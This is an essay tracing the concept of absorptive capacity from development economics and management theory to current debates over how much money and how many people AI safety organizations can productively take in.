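Hollis Chenery, an economist at the American aid agency, had proposed a simpler measure of absorptive capacity, which was how fast a country had managed to increase its investment while keeping it acceptably productive. If investment grew by 20% or 25% over five years, one could say that capacity was growing. The figures were easy to find, and nobody had to forecast the return on every project.

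Adler objected that a country may invest more simply because its people saved more or a donor became more generous. Some of the new investment may also be a mistake, while output rises for unrelated reasons. Suppose the country in the example goes from investing $20 million to $30 million because a donor offers the extra $10 million, and good rains bring a large harvest the same year. By Chenery's measure, its capacity has grown by half. But if the new projects earn 4% and the cut-off is 6%, its capacity is still $20 million.

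Past spending can also understate how much a country could absorb. A country that invested little may have had good projects but lacked the money for them. Past spending is better evidence when an economist also knows what the money earned and what would have happened without it, but needing this information makes the method much less simple.

### Do returns to aid really diminish?

Adler's schedule is a way of thinking about the question, but only data can show how steeply returns fall. Economists have since compared aid and growth across many countries and reached very different results. The main difficulty is that donors often send more aid to countries in trouble. A drought can cut growth and bring in aid in the same year, which makes the aid look useless or even harmful. Aid for schools may also take decades to affect growth.

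In *Counting Chickens When They Hatch* (2012), Michael Clemens, Steven Radelet and colleagues reanalysed the data from three influential studies, allowing time for aid to work. On average, increases in aid were followed by modest increases in investment and growth. The relationship varied greatly between countries and weakened at high levels of aid.

We would expect this pattern if absorptive capacity is a downward-sloping schedule. We would also expect it if donors who give very large amounts do so for political reasons and care less about results, so the pattern does not establish that a shortage of engineers or managers is the cause. An average across countries also cannot give a limit for any one country. Some countries may do well with amounts of aid that others would waste, depending on their co-operant factors and on how the donors behave.

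### Did Cohen and Levinthal borrow the phrase?

People kept using the term in its older sense. *Absorptive Capacity for Foreign Aid* (1993), a book from a Philippine research institute, came out three years after Cohen and Levinthal's paper and was about whether aid money leads to development.

Some management scholars believe their field took the phrase from this earlier use. *Possibilities of Knowledge Absorptive Capacity Research in the Field of Business Administration* (2021) begins with Adler, mentions articles on whole economies from 1977 and 1982, and states that Cohen and Levinthal adapted the concept to business organizations. It gives no evidence that the two had read any of this work.

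The 1990 paper provides none either. Cohen and Levinthal cite psychologists, organization theorists and economists who study innovation, but no work on development or foreign aid. They do not cite Adler, Rosenstein-Rodan, Horvat or Eckaus. Their reference list does include a book published by Brookings, but it is John Tilton's study of semiconductors.

*Origins, Definitions, and Operationalizations*, part of a handbook on organizational learning, instead traces the concept to research in the 1970s and 1980s, including Tilton's, which found that firms' own R&D helped them keep up with outside technology. This origin fits what Cohen and Levinthal cite much better. But the handbook also credits Ben Kedia and Rabi Bhagat with coining the term in a 1988 article on the transfer of technology between nations. They cannot have coined it, because Adler had used it in a title 23 years earlier. Cohen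 and Levinthal do not cite Kedia and Bhagat.

Leahy and Neary are more careful. In a footnote, they mention the older literature on development and say that Cohen and Levinthal "appear to have been the first" to apply the concept to individual firms. That leaves open whether Cohen and Levinthal borrowed it from that literature.

Cohen and Levinthal may have been influenced by earlier uses of the phrase even though they didn't cite any. They knew the economics of innovation well, and *The New Palgrave* had published Eckaus's entry in 1987, two years before their first paper on the subject. They could easily have come across the phrase and forgotten where. But "absorb" is also an ordinary word for taking in information, and two scholars writing about learning could have arrived at it on their own. Without a citation or a recollection from one of them, we can't confirm that they borrowed it.

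Whatever their history, the two concepts share the idea that what a recipient already has determines how much good a resource does. Knowledge is one of Adler's co-operant factors, and he came closest to Cohen and Levinthal when he wrote that a country might have a limited absorptive capacity for technical assistance, which consists largely of other people's knowledge. But he explained the limit by the time such help takes to work and by institutions and customs it cannot change. He did not say that people need some knowledge of a subject before they can learn more about it, which is the center of Cohen and Levinthal's theory.

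The mathematics is also similar, at least in Kamien and Zang's formula, which Leahy and Neary use as an illustration. As long as absorbing knowledge takes some effort, a firm gets less and less from each addition to the outside pool unless its own research grows too. The firm's research thus has the same role as engineers and managers in Adler's schedule. Cohen and Levinthal's own formula doesn't have these diminishing returns.

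### Stretching a concept or returning to one?

A donor who says that AI safety cannot absorb another billion dollars this year is making a claim with the same parts as Adler's: money, the projects and people needed to use it, a period of time and a lowest acceptable return, which is usually unstated. Cohen and Levinthal's definition does not include a lowest acceptable return. Turning their concept into the donor's claim also requires replacing knowledge with money and dropping the ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, which leaves very little of the original concept.

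Adler's use of the term is much closer to the way people talk about AI safety funding. He wrote mostly about countries, but he also discussed parts of an economy. He observed that a shortage of engineers in the highway department's planning office could limit investment in roads while factories and housing could still absorb more. A research field or a nonprofit is a smaller unit of the same kind. Eckaus even lists Edith Penrose's book on the growth of firms, in which she argues that managers limit how fast a firm can expand.

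People who talk about absorbing money therefore mostly mean the older concept, whether or not they have heard of Adler. It is harder to say where they got the words. An AI safety donor might have met the phrase in a management course or in development economics, which many effective altruists read because they are interested in global poverty, or might just have used a common English verb. Speakers stretch the management concept only when they rely on Cohen and Levinthal's theory, or on the evidence for it, to support a claim about money.

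## How do effective altruists and AI safety funders use the idea for money?

Effective altruists were estimating how much money a charity could use long before most of them talked about absorbing it. GiveWell, a charity evaluator founded in 2007, calls this "room for more funding". Even if a charity has an excellent record, a new donation funds only its future work, which may be less valuable.

GiveWell has acted on such judgments. In 2013 it stopped recommending the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets, because the charity had not yet committed much of the money it already held. GiveWell still thought bednets were a very good use of money, and it restored the recommendation a year later.

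Here, a single charity takes in the money, and the evaluator's standard serves the same purpose as Adler's cut-off rate. GiveWell could easily have developed this idea without reading Adler, since anyone who asks what the next dollar will do is likely to reach a similar one.

### From one charity to a whole movement

In 2015, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, argued that effective altruism's funding had grown faster than the number of people interested in the movement, especially for work on the long-term future, which includes AI safety. The result would be a funding "overhang", or more money than the available people could put to use.

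Others have since argued about whether AI safety is short of money or short of talent, and the answer depends partly on how good somebody has to be to count as talent. An organization that hires only researchers who could lead a team will have vacancies and unspent money, but if it lowers its standard, it may fill the vacancies and run out of money. Each shortage can also cause the other. Donors hold back when they see few promising projects, and there may be few because nobody has paid to train the people who would run them.

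In 2021, Todd roughly estimated the value of one more person well suited to finding big new projects, running them or evaluating grants. He judged that such a person would typically be as valuable as an extra donor giving more than $3 million a year, and often more than $10 million. This is one person's judgment, but it makes the claim that talent is scarce more precise.

In the same article, Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism and that about $420 million a year, or roughly 1% of that, was reaching projects. Since 2015, the committed money had grown by about 37% a year and annual spending by about 21%. Todd called all the figures extremely rough.

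To show how an overhang can grow, Todd assumed for simplicity that donors can spend 2% of their capital every year without running it down, that they want to employ 30% of the people in the movement, and that each person costs $100,000 a year.

| | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Committed capital | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| People in the movement | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Yearly income from the capital | $200 million | $1,000 million |
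| Yearly cost of employing 30% of the people | $75 million | $225 million |
| **Overhang** | **$125 million** | **$775 million** |

The overhang depends heavily on how much each person costs. If the same 2,250 people in 2021 had each needed $400,000 a year because their research used a lot of computing power, they would have cost $900 million, leaving an overhang of only $100 million. The overhang would also shrink if donors funded people outside the movement, such as academics. Todd acknowledged this, but thought some of the best opportunities needed people who shared effective altruists' way of thinking.

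Spending 1% a year also doesn't prove that donors had nowhere to put the rest. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which accounted for about 60% of the spending, had deliberately held its grants steady for several years while it evaluated its progress and built up its staff. Adler had made a similar objection to judging a country's capacity by its past investment.

A large part of the $46 billion was a stake in FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose value, Todd warned, "could easily fall 80%". FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, a few months after its charitable fund had promised AI safety projects roughly $32 million. Some people had quit their jobs to start organizations because this money was available. They then had to compete for about as much funding as there had been before, which was less than donors had planned for.

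Another 2021 contribution, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considered how money becomes AI safety research. Its author thought there was enough talent but not enough training, research groups or people to vet proposals. New groups also struggled to win grants without a track record, which they needed grants to build, so most would have to be started by researchers who had made their names in existing groups. If each group produces one new group every three years, 20 groups become 40 after three years and 80 after six, and more money does little to speed this up unless donors also change how groups form.

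Neither Todd nor the forum post cites Cohen and Levinthal or the development economists, but both describe a shortage of what Adler called co-operant factors, in this case trained people, organizations and someone to judge proposals. Todd also compares the movement's money, people and ideas to capital, labor and productivity in models of economic growth. He wrote about "deploying" money, and the forum post about spending it.

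### The expected windfall of 2026

In 2026 "absorb" became a common word for this, largely because people expected so much money from Anthropic and OpenAI. That July, Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* introduced a public discussion of the subject by warning that "money will arrive faster than anyone can currently absorb".

The discussion was about Ransohoff's May essay. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Ransohoff estimated that the stock market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. In that estimate, the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI accounted for about $220 billion, and the rest belonged to Anthropic's founders and employees.

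People who cite the essay give different figures for how much of this donors will spend each year. *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives about $50 billion and calls this fairly conservative. Pollard gives at least $37 billion. *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* gives a range of $37 billion to $100 billion but calls it all speculative.

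Most of the uncertainty comes from the value of the assets and the share that donors give away each year. The table keeps the assets at $370 billion and changes only the share.

| Share given away each year | Where the rate comes from | Yearly giving |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | What the very rich have usually given, according to Allardice | $4.4 billion |
| 5% | What American private foundations usually have to pay out | $18.5 billion |
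| 10% | The rate behind the lower estimates | $37 billion |
| 13.5% | The rate needed to reach the most quoted figure | $50 billion |

Charities preparing for $50 billion a year might therefore get less than a tenth of it, even if both companies keep their value.

The speakers at the Asterisk event were Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, and Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who has long criticized large-scale philanthropy. Berger thought 10% a year was not a crazy assumption, because these donors may want to spend quickly, but he stressed that everything depended on the value of two volatile companies. Reich said that even in earlier periods of great new wealth, the rich gave only 1% or 1.5% a year.

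Reich was particularly worried about donor-advised funds. A donor who puts shares into one gets the full tax benefit immediately, but the law sets no deadline for the money to reach a charity. The firm that runs the fund earns fees on what stays in it. Reich said that these funds "absorb potential philanthropic capital without producing any corresponding social benefit". This is a new sense of "absorb", in which a fund can take in any amount because it doesn't have to do anything with the money.

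Berger was less concerned, because these funds pay out around 20% a year on average, which is more than Ransohoff's estimate requires. Reich replied that the industry doesn't publish figures for each fund, and that an average can mask large differences between funds. If one donor empties a $10 million fund in a year and another leaves the same amount untouched, the two funds together have paid out 50%.

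Reich also gave a reason why the estimate might be too low. Some of the new donors believe that AI will bring great abundance within 10 or 20 years. If they are right, there will be less need for philanthropy afterwards, so they should spend most of their money before then.

Berger compared $40 billion a year with the 2025 cuts to American foreign aid, and argued that donors could at least replace what the government had stopped paying for. This is a sensible way to estimate capacity, since programs of that size were running until recently. But aid organizations have presumably lost staff since the cuts, so the capacity may be shrinking. AI safety also has no comparable set of defunded programs to restore.

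### How much of the money has arrived?

*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion on November 18, 2026, by selling 980 million shares at $83 each. The next day, the news site TechCrunch estimated that the company's charitable commitments were worth about $156 billion. The estimate included the 5% of its stock that Anthropic has put into a Public Benefit Fund, the shares that employees have pledged, and the shares Anthropic will add to those pledges, up to three for each one an employee gives. It excluded the founders' own pledge.

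By the following Monday, the share price had fallen and the same commitments were worth about $144 billion. That $12 billion drop is more than the total Coefficient Giving has directed to all causes since 2014, which Pollard puts at over $8 billion.

Hardly any of this has reached a charity. The fund has no timetable for giving, most employees must wait until spring, and the founders may have to hold most of their shares for up to a year. Canelakes lists smaller commitments that Anthropic has made separately, including $200 million to study and address AI's effects on work and $150 million for a fellowship that places people at nonprofits to help them use AI. Anthropic has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. This is policy spending rather than charity, although many people in AI safety would consider it part of their field.

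The OpenAI Foundation has started sooner. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's latest tax filing, which values its stake in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. The foundation granted about $41 million that year, or 0.02% of the stake. The comparison is a little unfair, because the foundation began the year with only $14 million on hand and OpenAI did not complete its restructuring until October.

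In March 2026, the chair of the OpenAI Foundation's board announced that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) also mentions a longer-term commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and to what the foundation calls AI resilience. By December, the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

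Some of these grants are small. In October, the foundation gave $50 million to 163 American nonprofits, about $307,000 each on average, to explore how AI could help their communities (OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists them all). A foundation can clearly give away a billion dollars fairly quickly if it funds many kinds of work. But this is evidence about the whole nonprofit sector, and only a small part of the money is for AI safety.

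So far, donors have been delayed mostly by rules about selling shares and the time it takes to set up a foundation. Nobody has yet seen what happens when the full amount arrives.

### Why growth can fail

Allardice, the head of GiveDirectly, distinguishes between absorbing money and doing good with it, and gives four reasons why charities fail to do more good as they grow. Allardice doubts that $50 billion a year will arrive, but thinks charities are badly unprepared for even a smaller increase.

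The first is that a program may work less well when it is larger. In Kenya, researchers tested a plan to hire extra teachers on short contracts, assigning some schools to a nonprofit and others to the government. Test scores rose by 0.18 standard deviations where the nonprofit ran the program, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. The researchers detected no effect where the government ran it. This is a serious problem for charities that plan to show a program works and then hand it to a ministry.

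Good programs can also run out of useful ways to spend money. The Against Malaria Foundation spends roughly $100 million to $150 million a year and estimates that the world's unmet need for bednet funding is in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Allardice thinks donors should fund the foundation up to that limit, but the limit is small compared with the money donors expect to have.

Growing quickly can also harm an organization. GiveDirectly needs one or two years to open in a new country, because it has to obtain permits, arrange mobile payments and hire a director whom both the government and local people trust. In its early years, it neglected relations with officials. When a rumor spread in Uganda that its cash payments were buying votes, no one in the government knew GiveDirectly well enough to defend it. The government shut it down, and GiveDirectly took two years to recover.

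The last reason is that organizations break down as they grow. Decisions pile up on a few leaders, and nobody can check the quality of the work in person anymore.

During the pandemic in 2020, GiveDirectly went from delivering $40 million a year to about $250 million, and hundreds of thousands of families received money when little other help was available. GiveDirectly absorbed the increase, but Allardice writes that the growth nearly broke the organization, that many staff burned out, and that in several places it avoided disaster only by luck. A donor who looked only at the payments would have concluded that GiveDirectly could grow sixfold in a year, and might have asked it to do so again.

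The case shows that an organization can grow very fast if it has a simple program and an emergency to respond to. Most AI safety groups don't have a program as simple as giving people cash, or a comparable way to count what they deliver.

Allardice concludes that the program and the organization running it each have a limit on how much money they can use well, and that the lower of the two determines how much good the money does. If a program could usefully spend $500 million a year but the charity running it can manage only $50 million, a donor should plan on $50 million and perhaps pay for better management.

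More money can even do harm. Allardice has worked on hundreds of political and corporate campaigns, and has often seen large ones provoke organized opposition or lead the other side to raise more money. This matters for AI safety because a growing share of the work is political. A campaign can have a negative return if it turns neutral politicians into opponents. In Adler's schedule, returns fall as investment rises, but he was thinking of dams and factories, whose worst outcome is usually a low return.

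Allardice cites a management consultant on how growth makes companies complicated, and an economist who studies why programs lose their effect. Allardice cites neither Cohen and Levinthal nor Adler, though Adler had described some of the same limits.

### Many small recipients instead of a few large ones

Staff at Dimagi, a company that makes software for health workers, replied that Allardice and others think too much about large charities. The Dimagi staff argued that thousands of small local organizations in sub-Saharan Africa could each use about $1 million a year. These organizations would never have to become large, so they would avoid many of the problems of growth.

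Dimagi runs a platform called Connect, which pays local groups for each service they deliver, after checking records such as photographs and locations. To reach $1 million, a group might send out 100 workers who each bring vitamins and deworming medicine to 130 children a week. That is 676,000 visits a year, or about $1 million at $1.50 each.

When people measure absorptive capacity in dollars, as in this calculation, a group can increase it just by charging more. GiveWell has studied a similar program that cost $2.74 per child. At that price, the same workers would absorb about $1.85 million a year without visiting any more children.

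The platform has been tried on a much smaller scale than Dimagi's staff propose. By July 2026, 58 groups in 14 countries had delivered 1.5 million services. In 2025, Dimagi funded 40 groups for child health work, nearly all starting with contracts below $5,000. Five performed too poorly to continue, and another five finished their trials after the money had run out. The other 30 received larger contracts, although the slowest third took two or three times as long to finish as the fastest.

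Starting small and dropping the groups that do badly is a good way to find capable recipients. But Dimagi's staff only estimate that more than half of their groups could handle $1 million a year, and they admit they have no strong evidence that thousands of such groups exist. To spend $1 billion this way, donors would need about 1,000 groups, 17 times as many as have delivered anything through Connect.

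Like Allardice, Dimagi's staff have an interest in the answer, and both tell readers to discount their claims. Dimagi runs the platform that would pay the small groups, and about 20% of program funding goes to running the contracts, which would be about $200 million on $1 billion.

Dimagi's staff accept that a program can run out of useful work, and that policy work and long-term relations with governments may need a large organization. Their method suits services that an outsider can count and check. Much AI safety research can't be checked this way. For example, a photograph can't show whether a researcher has understood why a model deceives its users. Splitting the money among more groups could still help AI safety, but somebody would have to judge each group's work.

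Dimagi's staff use the full phrase "absorptive capacity", again without citing its history. They mean the amount of money that local groups can spend on cost-effective services, which is very close to what Adler meant.

### What AI safety spends and could use

No figure for what donors spend on AI safety is both complete and current. The available figures cover different work, so readers can measure growth only by comparing figures from the same source.

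| Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About $9 million | An estimate for the whole field |
| 2019 | About $40 million | Money from effective altruists |
| 2022 | About $73 million | All AI safety grants by Open Philanthropy |
| 2024 | $40 million | Grants by Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team |
| 2025 | More than $140 million | Grants by the same team |
| 2026 | More than $130 million | OpenAI Foundation grants for AI resilience, not yet final when announced |

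The apparent fall between 2022 and 2024 is probably because the later figure leaves out policy work. The OpenAI Foundation's figure, by contrast, is too broad. Zaremba explains in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the program covers biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as AI model safety. An equal split would give model safety about $33 million, but the foundation hasn't said how it will divide the money.

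None of the figures includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

The most useful evidence about capacity is Coefficient Giving's growth from $40 million to over $140 million in one year. Its technical team roughly tripled over the same period, and its staff report that the good done per dollar stayed about the same. If they are right, the field could have used more money than it received in 2024. But the staff were judging their own grants, and research often takes years to prove useful. They were also trying to recruit more grantmakers, which gave them a reason to emphasize that good projects were going unfunded.

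Even if returns were flat up to $140 million, they may fall steeply before funding reaches $1 billion. In Chuzeville's scenario for 2028, the field can responsibly use a little less than $1 billion.

The AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). A few years earlier, Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was $265,000. If the Redwood grant covers one year, another $1 billion a year would pay for about 28 more organizations of that size, and if it covers three years, about 83. Either number is large for a field in which new groups mostly come from existing ones.

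How much AI safety can absorb also depends on whose money it is. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's grants, cannot legally fund political campaigns and has chosen not to fund some other kinds of work. Coefficient Giving therefore recommends some projects to outside donors, and estimates that these typically do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. So Good Ventures might be right to hold back its next $10 million even when an Anthropic employee with the same standards could spend $10 million well.

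## What does it mean for an organization to absorb people?

In Cohen and Levinthal's theory, people carry much of a firm's absorptive capacity. When the director of an AI safety group says it cannot absorb more researchers, people are what it would absorb. One new employee can fill both roles. An electrochemist who joins the battery manufacturer brings knowledge the firm lacked, but also takes up colleagues' time for a while.

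### Can a firm buy absorptive capacity by hiring?

Cohen and Levinthal thought a firm that wanted to combine new absorptive capacity with the rest of its work could only partly buy it, whether by hiring people, paying consultants or taking over another company. A newcomer may know the science thoroughly and still not know what the firm needs, how its departments get things done or which outsiders it relies on. Most of this is unwritten, so people learn it by working there.

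As evidence of how long that takes, they cite research that first appeared as Lee and Allen's *Organizational Integration of New Technical Staff* (1981). Lee and Allen studied the research laboratory of a large American chemical company. On randomly chosen days over fifteen weeks, the laboratory's scientists and engineers ticked the names of everyone they had discussed a technical subject with. Lee and Allen then compared 68 people who had worked there for less than two years with 175 who had been there longer.

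The newcomers were knowledgeable. About 70% had worked elsewhere before, and on average they published more than twice as many papers a year as the veterans. But they had clearly fewer technical conversations than the veterans with departments such as marketing and production. They also had fewer inside the laboratory, about 25 a week compared with 29, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

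The gap was widest among engineers who developed new products and processes. Newcomers in this group had less than a third as many contacts with other divisions of the laboratory as veterans, and only a sixth as many where markets or technology were changing fast. Development projects tended to do better when their staff had more of these contacts. New researchers also had few contacts outside their division, but this did not seem to harm their projects. Lee and Allen's explanation is that researchers use much the same terms and standards everywhere, whereas engineers have to learn how their particular company designs things.

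The study supports Cohen and Levinthal less firmly than their citation suggests. Lee and Allen took the figure of about two years from an unpublished 1971 dissertation and used it to decide whom to count as new. They did not measure how long newcomers take to fit in. They also compared different people at a single point in time, so veterans may have looked well connected partly because isolated colleagues had already left.

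Their distinction between research and development may still apply to AI safety. MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. At the companies that build the most capable models, some employees look for new safety methods and others build those methods into products. The companies fill the product jobs largely with their own engineers, who already know their systems and standards. An independent research group can probably put a new researcher to work sooner than one of these companies can use an outsider on a product team.

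### Penrose's limit on growth

Cohen and Levinthal explain why newcomers take time to become useful, but not how many a firm can take in at once. Edith Penrose had addressed that question in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), where she traced the limit on a firm's growth to its managers.

*Edith Penrose's (1959) Contributions to the Resource-based View of Strategic Management* (Kor and Mahoney, 2004) quotes a passage that describes a management team as "a collection of individuals who have had experience in working together". A firm can hire individuals but not that shared experience. Only the existing managers can make newcomers part of the team, which leaves them less time for other work. If the firm expands faster than its people can gain experience with each other, it becomes less efficient.

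Mahoney (2009), in *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959)*, explains that a firm's current managers determine how many new ones it can absorb in the next period, a constraint economists call the Penrose effect. Once the newcomers know the firm and the expansion no longer needs much planning, the managers have time again and the firm can grow further. Penrose's limit therefore applies to how fast a firm grows, not to its eventual size.

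Suppose an AI safety nonprofit has ten experienced staff, and each can bring in one newcomer every two years. The table shows how many staff would be able to bring in others.

| | Start | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years | 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers can bring in others after two years | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Newcomers can bring in others after four years | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
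| After two years, but half of them leave or do not want to supervise | 10 | 15 | 23 | 34 | 51 |

Now a donor offers enough money to hire 30 people immediately. The nonprofit can take in only ten properly. If it hires all 30, each experienced person has three newcomers to look after, so the newcomers learn less and the experienced staff do little research of their own. The donor might do more good by paying to shorten the training or persuade people to supervise. In the example, either change could roughly triple the number of experienced staff after eight years.

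The nonprofit could also hire experienced people from another AI safety group, but that group would then lose a supervisor, leaving the field with no more than before. Hiring managers from outside the field would increase the total. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) reports that research managers need some familiarity with AI safety research but often don't need to be great researchers, and that project managers and executive coaches can do the job well. If so, the field can hire some of what it lacks after all, although these managers would still need time to learn how a particular group works.

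### How effective altruists came to talk about absorbing people

Effective altruists first discussed this problem as a lack of "scalable" uses for people. In a podcast interview, Nick Beckstead compared their movement with Teach for America, which trains large numbers of talented people for one clearly defined job in schools. Effective altruism had no comparable job serving its most valued goals, except perhaps earning money to donate. Beckstead doubted that the movement needed 2,000 people working on AI strategy.

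Kulveit (2019), in *What to do with people?*, quotes this interview and proposes building more layers of organization as an answer. Nobody can coordinate 10,000 people directly, and even 200 local groups are hard for one office to manage. But 5 to 25 regional coordinators could each look after 8 to 40 groups. Kulveit thought the same approach could work for career advice and research, with established organizations passing on their methods and less urgent questions to others.

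Kulveit also described how several hundred similar people, all looking for the best job, end up applying for the same one while other work goes undone. Kulveit roughly estimated that the applicants for some jobs together spent years of work competing for them.

More layers of organization need more coordinators, and it is not obvious where they would come from. One critic replied that the best-known organizations had enough structure but too few managers, with about a hundred people who needed a manager for every one willing to manage others. The critic concluded that applicants should start something themselves instead of looking for someone to manage them. Kulveit expected the movement to contain many people able to do this, though that is hard to test in advance.

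The word "absorb" came into the discussion by analogy with money. The talk *Building backwards* starts from the idea of room for more funding, under which an excellent charity may be able to absorb only $500,000. It then applies the same idea to careers. *High absorbency career paths*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a career "high absorbency" if many people can enter it before it fills up. The post lists policy work as high absorbency and AI safety research as low.

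In the post's main example, 100 people choose between two careers. Career A has room for two people, and career B has room for 100 but does half as much good per person. If everyone applies for A, 98 people fail to get in, and the post suggests that many would then give up on both. Counting each person in A as 2 and each person in B as 1, the results are:

- Two people in A and 98 in B: 102
- Everyone in B: 100
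- Everyone applies for A, and those rejected give up: 4

Some of the people rejected from A would presumably turn to B, but applying for A first would match everyone going straight into B only if about 98% of those rejected did so. However, employers can choose better from 100 people than from two, which is a reason to want many applicants that the example leaves out. If the best two researchers achieve 50 times as much as an average pair, their employer should want to see all 100 applicants.

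A commenter asked whether absorbency was another name for how quickly returns diminish. Suppose the first person in one career adds 1,000 units of value and each further person adds 10 fewer than the one before, while in another career the first person adds 200 and each further person adds 1 fewer. The 81st person in the first career then adds 200, so from that point people should start entering the second. This is Adler's schedule with people in place of money, so AI safety research need not have a fixed number of places.

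In 2023, a researcher who had just founded an AI safety organization made the opposite complaint on the same forum, arguing that existing groups were growing too slowly to absorb the good people who applied. The founder guessed there were 2 to 20 times as many able applicants as places. The lower figure counts people who could contribute meaningfully within a month, and the higher figure those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. So this estimate also depends on a cut-off, which is how long an employer is willing to wait for a new hire to contribute.

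The founder wanted the field to grow tenfold every two years. For that, each person in it would have to bring in nine others in two years, compared with one in the nonprofit example. New organizations could help only if they led more people to become supervisors. The founder thought they would, because many potential mentors worked at large companies where they did little mentoring, and because fairly junior people often make good mentors. This may be right, but someone who leaves a group where they were already training newcomers to start an organization doesn't add a supervisor to the field. The founder also admitted to being biased, having just started an organization.

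### Applicants and places in 2025 and 2026

Most newcomers to AI safety research now enter through fellowships, which usually last a few months and pair them with a mentor. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of material collected that April, reports that many of these programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Even so, it projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026.

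That is a large number for a small field. *Safety Research & Resources*, an online reference page, estimates that technical AI safety had about 600 staff in 2025 and was growing by 21% a year, or roughly 130 more jobs. MATS, one of the most prestigious programs, says that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work in AI safety. If 80% of this year's fellows did the same, at least 1,600 people would enter a field of about 600.

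The headcount is very rough, some people complete more than one fellowship, and others go back to university or replace people who leave. But unless the headcount is far too low, most of this year's fellows cannot be moving into new technical jobs in the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* itself warns that MATS may place its fellows better than other programs, and that little is known about what happens to the rest.

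Many programs nonetheless leave some places empty. They may receive thousands of applications and have little time to read each one, and even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. So an empty place may mean that nobody suitable applied, or that the program rejected someone suitable.

After the fellowship, junior researchers have difficulty finding someone to work under. The people MATS Research interviewed said that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring falls, and that this stops organizations from growing even when they have money. Organizations therefore look for experienced people who can work almost alone from the start, and rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust. Research managers are especially scarce, which 80,000 Hours suggests is partly because people who care about AI safety generally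 want to do research themselves.

This is close to what Penrose predicted, but it comes from interviews, not from measurements of organizations as they grew. MATS Research also raises money to train junior researchers, so it has some stake in how people see the problem. However, a shortage of mentors is an awkward finding for an organization whose trainees need them.

Operations staff, who handle work such as hiring, budgets and contracts, are scarce for a different reason. Many of these jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet the employer's expectations. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, employers want senior people who care about the mission, but mostly find juniors who care or seniors who do not. One good head of operations might allow an organization to hire several more researchers.

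### Four claims in one sentence

An organization that says it cannot absorb more people may be short of money, suitable applicants, people to supervise them, or work worth giving them. An outsider could tell these shortages apart because each would leave different evidence.

| What is short | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The organization rejects people it thinks are good enough and has time to supervise, then hires them when a grant arrives | It has unspent money for salaries |
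| Suitable applicants | Jobs stay open although the organization has money and supervisors | People it rejected do similar work well elsewhere |
| Managers or mentors | Work gets worse after a burst of hiring, or one new manager makes room for several researchers | Experienced staff have time to spare for newcomers |
| Worthwhile projects | Leaders who have money, people and supervisors cannot name good work for the next person | Leaders have a list of good projects that nobody has time to do |

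A shortage of mentors can look like a shortage of suitable applicants. If nobody has time to train newcomers, the organization will accept only people who need no training, and will report that hardly any applicants are good enough. A funder could ask the organization which rejected applicants it would have hired with one more mentor. If it can name ten, another mentor would help more than another recruitment campaign.

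Programs could test their admission standards by tracking the people they turn down. Similar fellowships often use different criteria, so some people rejected by one will get into another. If these people do as well as the fellows who got into both, the first program is probably rejecting good people. A program with empty places could also admit a few randomly chosen applicants from just below its usual standard.

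A shortage of projects is harder to separate from a shortage of people, because someone has to think of the projects. MATS Research found that most current demand was for researchers who can quickly run experiments on an existing agenda. But it suspects that people who can set new agendas would be worth more to the field, since each creates work for others.

The interviews suggest that technical research mostly lacks mentors and managers, while senior operations jobs seem to lack suitable applicants. But MATS Research also heard from some large organizations that clearly had room to grow but could not hire because of internal headcount rules. Changing those rules would help them more than money or mentors.

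### Do AI agents ease the limit?

The people MATS Research interviewed expected AI agents to move Penrose's limit rather than remove it. An agent that can write code and run experiments does some of a junior researcher's work, and nobody has to spend two years teaching it how the organization works. But senior engineers got much more out of agents than juniors did, because they noticed when code was badly designed and could say how to fix it. Juniors often accepted the bad code, and somebody had to rewrite it later. The interviewees expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical work and more people who can choose good research questions and check the results.

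Those interviews are a year old, and agents have improved a lot since, so bad code may already be a smaller problem. People who can judge whether a result is true and worth pursuing could remain scarce for longer. If they do, adding agents will give the same few senior people more results to check.

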